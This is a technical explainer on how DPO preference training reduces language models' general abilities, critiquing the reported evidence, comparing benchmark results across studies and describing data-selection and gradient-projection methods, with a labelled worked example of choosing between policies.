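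For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the preference margin and the logic score was −0.91. A developer who chose the run with the largest margin would probably have picked one of the worst at logic. For Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, so those 13 runs show no clear relation.

The evidence is thin. The logic score averages only three questions. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62 on them, for an average of +0.04. Each main run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step, far less than ordinary preference training. LLaMA's logic score hardly changed across the 13 runs and was −0.95 at β = 0.01. The correlation of −0.91 means that these small changes followed the margin closely, not that the model lost much ability.

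Pollanen also interprets β in the opposite way from most of the field, describing a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure". In the DPO objective, a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model, so the runs that Pollanen calls most strongly aligned are the ones with the strongest penalty on distance from that model.

The paper gives no formula for its margin, so it is unclear whether the margin includes the factor β. The published figures for Mistral suggest that it does.

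| β | Reported margin | Gap in log-ratios if the margin includes β (nats) | Gap if it does not (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 530 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | 8.3 |

A weaker penalty should let the policy separate the two responses more widely. The third column shows this pattern, but the fourth shows the reverse. The margins therefore probably include β, so part of their variation would come from β rather than from what the model learned. Dividing all 13 of Mistral's margins by β changes their correlation with the logic score from +0.27 to about −0.6. LLaMA's correlation might change too, so neither correlation is a reliable estimate of how preference learning affects logic.

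Two of the paper's other findings are open to question. It reports that Mistral did best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at β = 0.02, and argues that this result hid damage to the model's logic. But the logic score at that β was −0.02, the fourth highest of the 13. The paper also reports that training at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 gave a lower logic score than training at 0.01 alone (−0.12 against +0.29, over five seeds). The two-stage runs had twice as many steps, so longer training could explain the difference.

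### Uneven losses on standard benchmarks

Larger benchmarks give firmer evidence that losses are uneven. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built models in which a number λ sets the amount of preference training. At λ = 0 the model behaves like the supervised fine-tuned model, and at λ = 1 like the model trained with DPO. Setting λ = 2 doubles DPO's change to the model's scores for each next token, which approximates training with half the β. The last column of the table is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

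| Model | λ | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 82.2% | 71.4% | 56.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 72.7% | 70.4% | 58.4% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 65.5% | 69.3% | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 57.0% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 60.7% | 59.9% | 56.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 54.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 34.3% |

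Qwen's win rate rose sixfold while its mathematics score fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. The score had already dropped by 9.5 points at λ = 1, the trained model, and the rest of the fall came from going beyond it. Llama gained 3.6 points at λ = 1 and was 2.3 points below its starting score at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which fits Llama's results but not Qwen's in mathematics. GSM8K scoring depends on finding the final number in a response, so someone would have to read Qwen's answers to rule out a change of format as a cause of the drop.

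Qwen also got worse at answering follow-up questions. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades the answers to two consecutive questions, its first-answer score rose from 7.43 at λ = 0 to 8.51 at λ = 2, but its second-answer score fell from 7.01 to 5.58. Llama's second-answer score rose from 6.43 to 7.04. In one conversation, a model solved a puzzle about coloured cars, but when asked to list the colours in order, it ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colours. The preference data contained only single exchanges, and a test limited to them would not have detected Qwen's loss.

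Neither the Llama nor the Qwen family is reliably more robust. Sun and colleagues used DPO to make similar models safer and found the opposite pattern. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% to 41.2%, while Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 64.3% to 63.2%. The two studies used different starting versions of the models and different training data, so a developer can't assume that a model will keep an ability just because a similar one did.

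Some studies find no loss. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the DPO loss so that it pushes less hard against a rejected response that a reward model scores almost as highly as the preferred one. The paper reports maintained performance on six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. Such a result shows equivalence only if the interval for every benchmark lies within a stated margin. Other studies find gains, such as the rise in TruthfulQA scores for both models in the table. UltraFeedback, the preference data for those models, rewards honesty, so this gain may be a direct effect of the training and is weak evidence about unrelated abilities. Averaging such a gain with a loss in mathematics makes the loss look smaller than it is.

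### Reducing the tax by selecting data

Some preference pairs do more damage than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) proposes BALIGN, a method for removing the more damaging ones before training. BALIGN scores every pair on three features and keeps the 5% with the lowest total risk.

- **Reference margin.** This is the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the preferred response, minus the same figure for the rejected one. If it is large and positive, the pair teaches little that is new. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong tendency in the model.
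- **Length difference.** When one response is much longer than the other, length can dominate the training signal.
- **Word overlap with general tests.** The method compares the vocabulary of each pair with that of the general tasks, and treats high overlap as a sign that the two kinds of training will interfere.

To check each feature, Kim and colleagues split a preference dataset into five equal parts by that feature and trained a separate model on each part. Training on the part with the least extreme reference margins lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 0.1 points, while training on the most extreme part lowered it by 3.5. Length difference had a similar but less regular effect. Word overlap had little effect on general ability, but models learned the preferences less well from pairs with more overlap.

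The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on helpfulness. The average also includes MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Pairs used in training | Change in the five-test average (points) | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 61.6% |
| All 43,835 | −5.4 | −9.9 | −8.6 | −3.7 | 65.4% |
| Random 5% | −2.1 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −7.3 | 64.8% |
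| 5% selected by BALIGN | −0.9 | −2.1 | +0.7 | −1.8 | 66.3% |

The selected pairs produced the smallest average loss and the highest ranking accuracy, but much of the benefit came from using fewer pairs. Training takes about 1,000 steps on the full dataset and about 50 on 5% of it. Across two models and two kinds of preference, training on a random 5% of the pairs removed between 51% and 80% of the average loss.

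The advantage of selection over random choice is less certain. It averages 1.2 points in the table, and 1.1 of those come from HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. The two models differed by nine problems. Kim and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. They also tuned the method on other questions from the same benchmarks, so a fair check would use new benchmarks. The evidence for selection is stronger in the preference results. For harmlessness, Llama's ranking accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.1% with selected pairs and to 52.3% with random ones, while general ability fell by nearly the same amount in both cases.

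Sun and colleagues keep the data and change the training updates instead. Every few steps, their program computes the gradients of the loss on small sets of general examples. It then removes the part of each safety update that points along those gradients, so a small step should leave the loss on those examples almost unchanged. Llama scored 63.8% on IFEval after safety training with this method and 41.2% after safety training without it. The method also made the model somewhat less safe than it would otherwise have been, since Llama scored 85.9% instead of 97.7% on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests.

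The protection depends on which examples the developer includes. When the examples covered only helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. With examples about truthfulness added, it scored 3.4%. A developer who uses either approach still has to test abilities that did not influence the choice of data or examples.

### A worked choice

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trained three policies from the same fine-tuned model and tested them on six general tasks, with a margin of ±5 points on each.

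| Policy | Reward accuracy | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | Reverse KL (nats per response) | Worst task change (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 61% | 5 | −14 (assigning labels) | −18 to −10 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 9 | −2 (translation) | −4 to 0 |
| C | 67% | 52% | 3 | −3 (arithmetic) | −8 to +2 |

A looks better than B on reward accuracy and KL divergence alone, because it has learned more of the preferences and stayed closer to the reference model. Its win rate is also a point higher, but a lead that small is well within sampling error for 500 prompts. The loss in labelling is real, since the whole interval lies below −5.

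C stayed closest to the reference model, but the arithmetic test had too few questions to show whether C lost more than 5 points. A larger test would settle this, but C still would not be the best choice, because its answers are hardly better than the fine-tuned model's.

The developer should choose B if the intervals for its other five tasks also lie within ±5 points. B's higher KL divergence is acceptable for the abilities tested, but it is a reason to test B on a few more tasks before release, especially any that users need and the first six did not cover. If any of these tests shows a loss, the developer can retrain on fewer or better-chosen pairs and run all the tests again.
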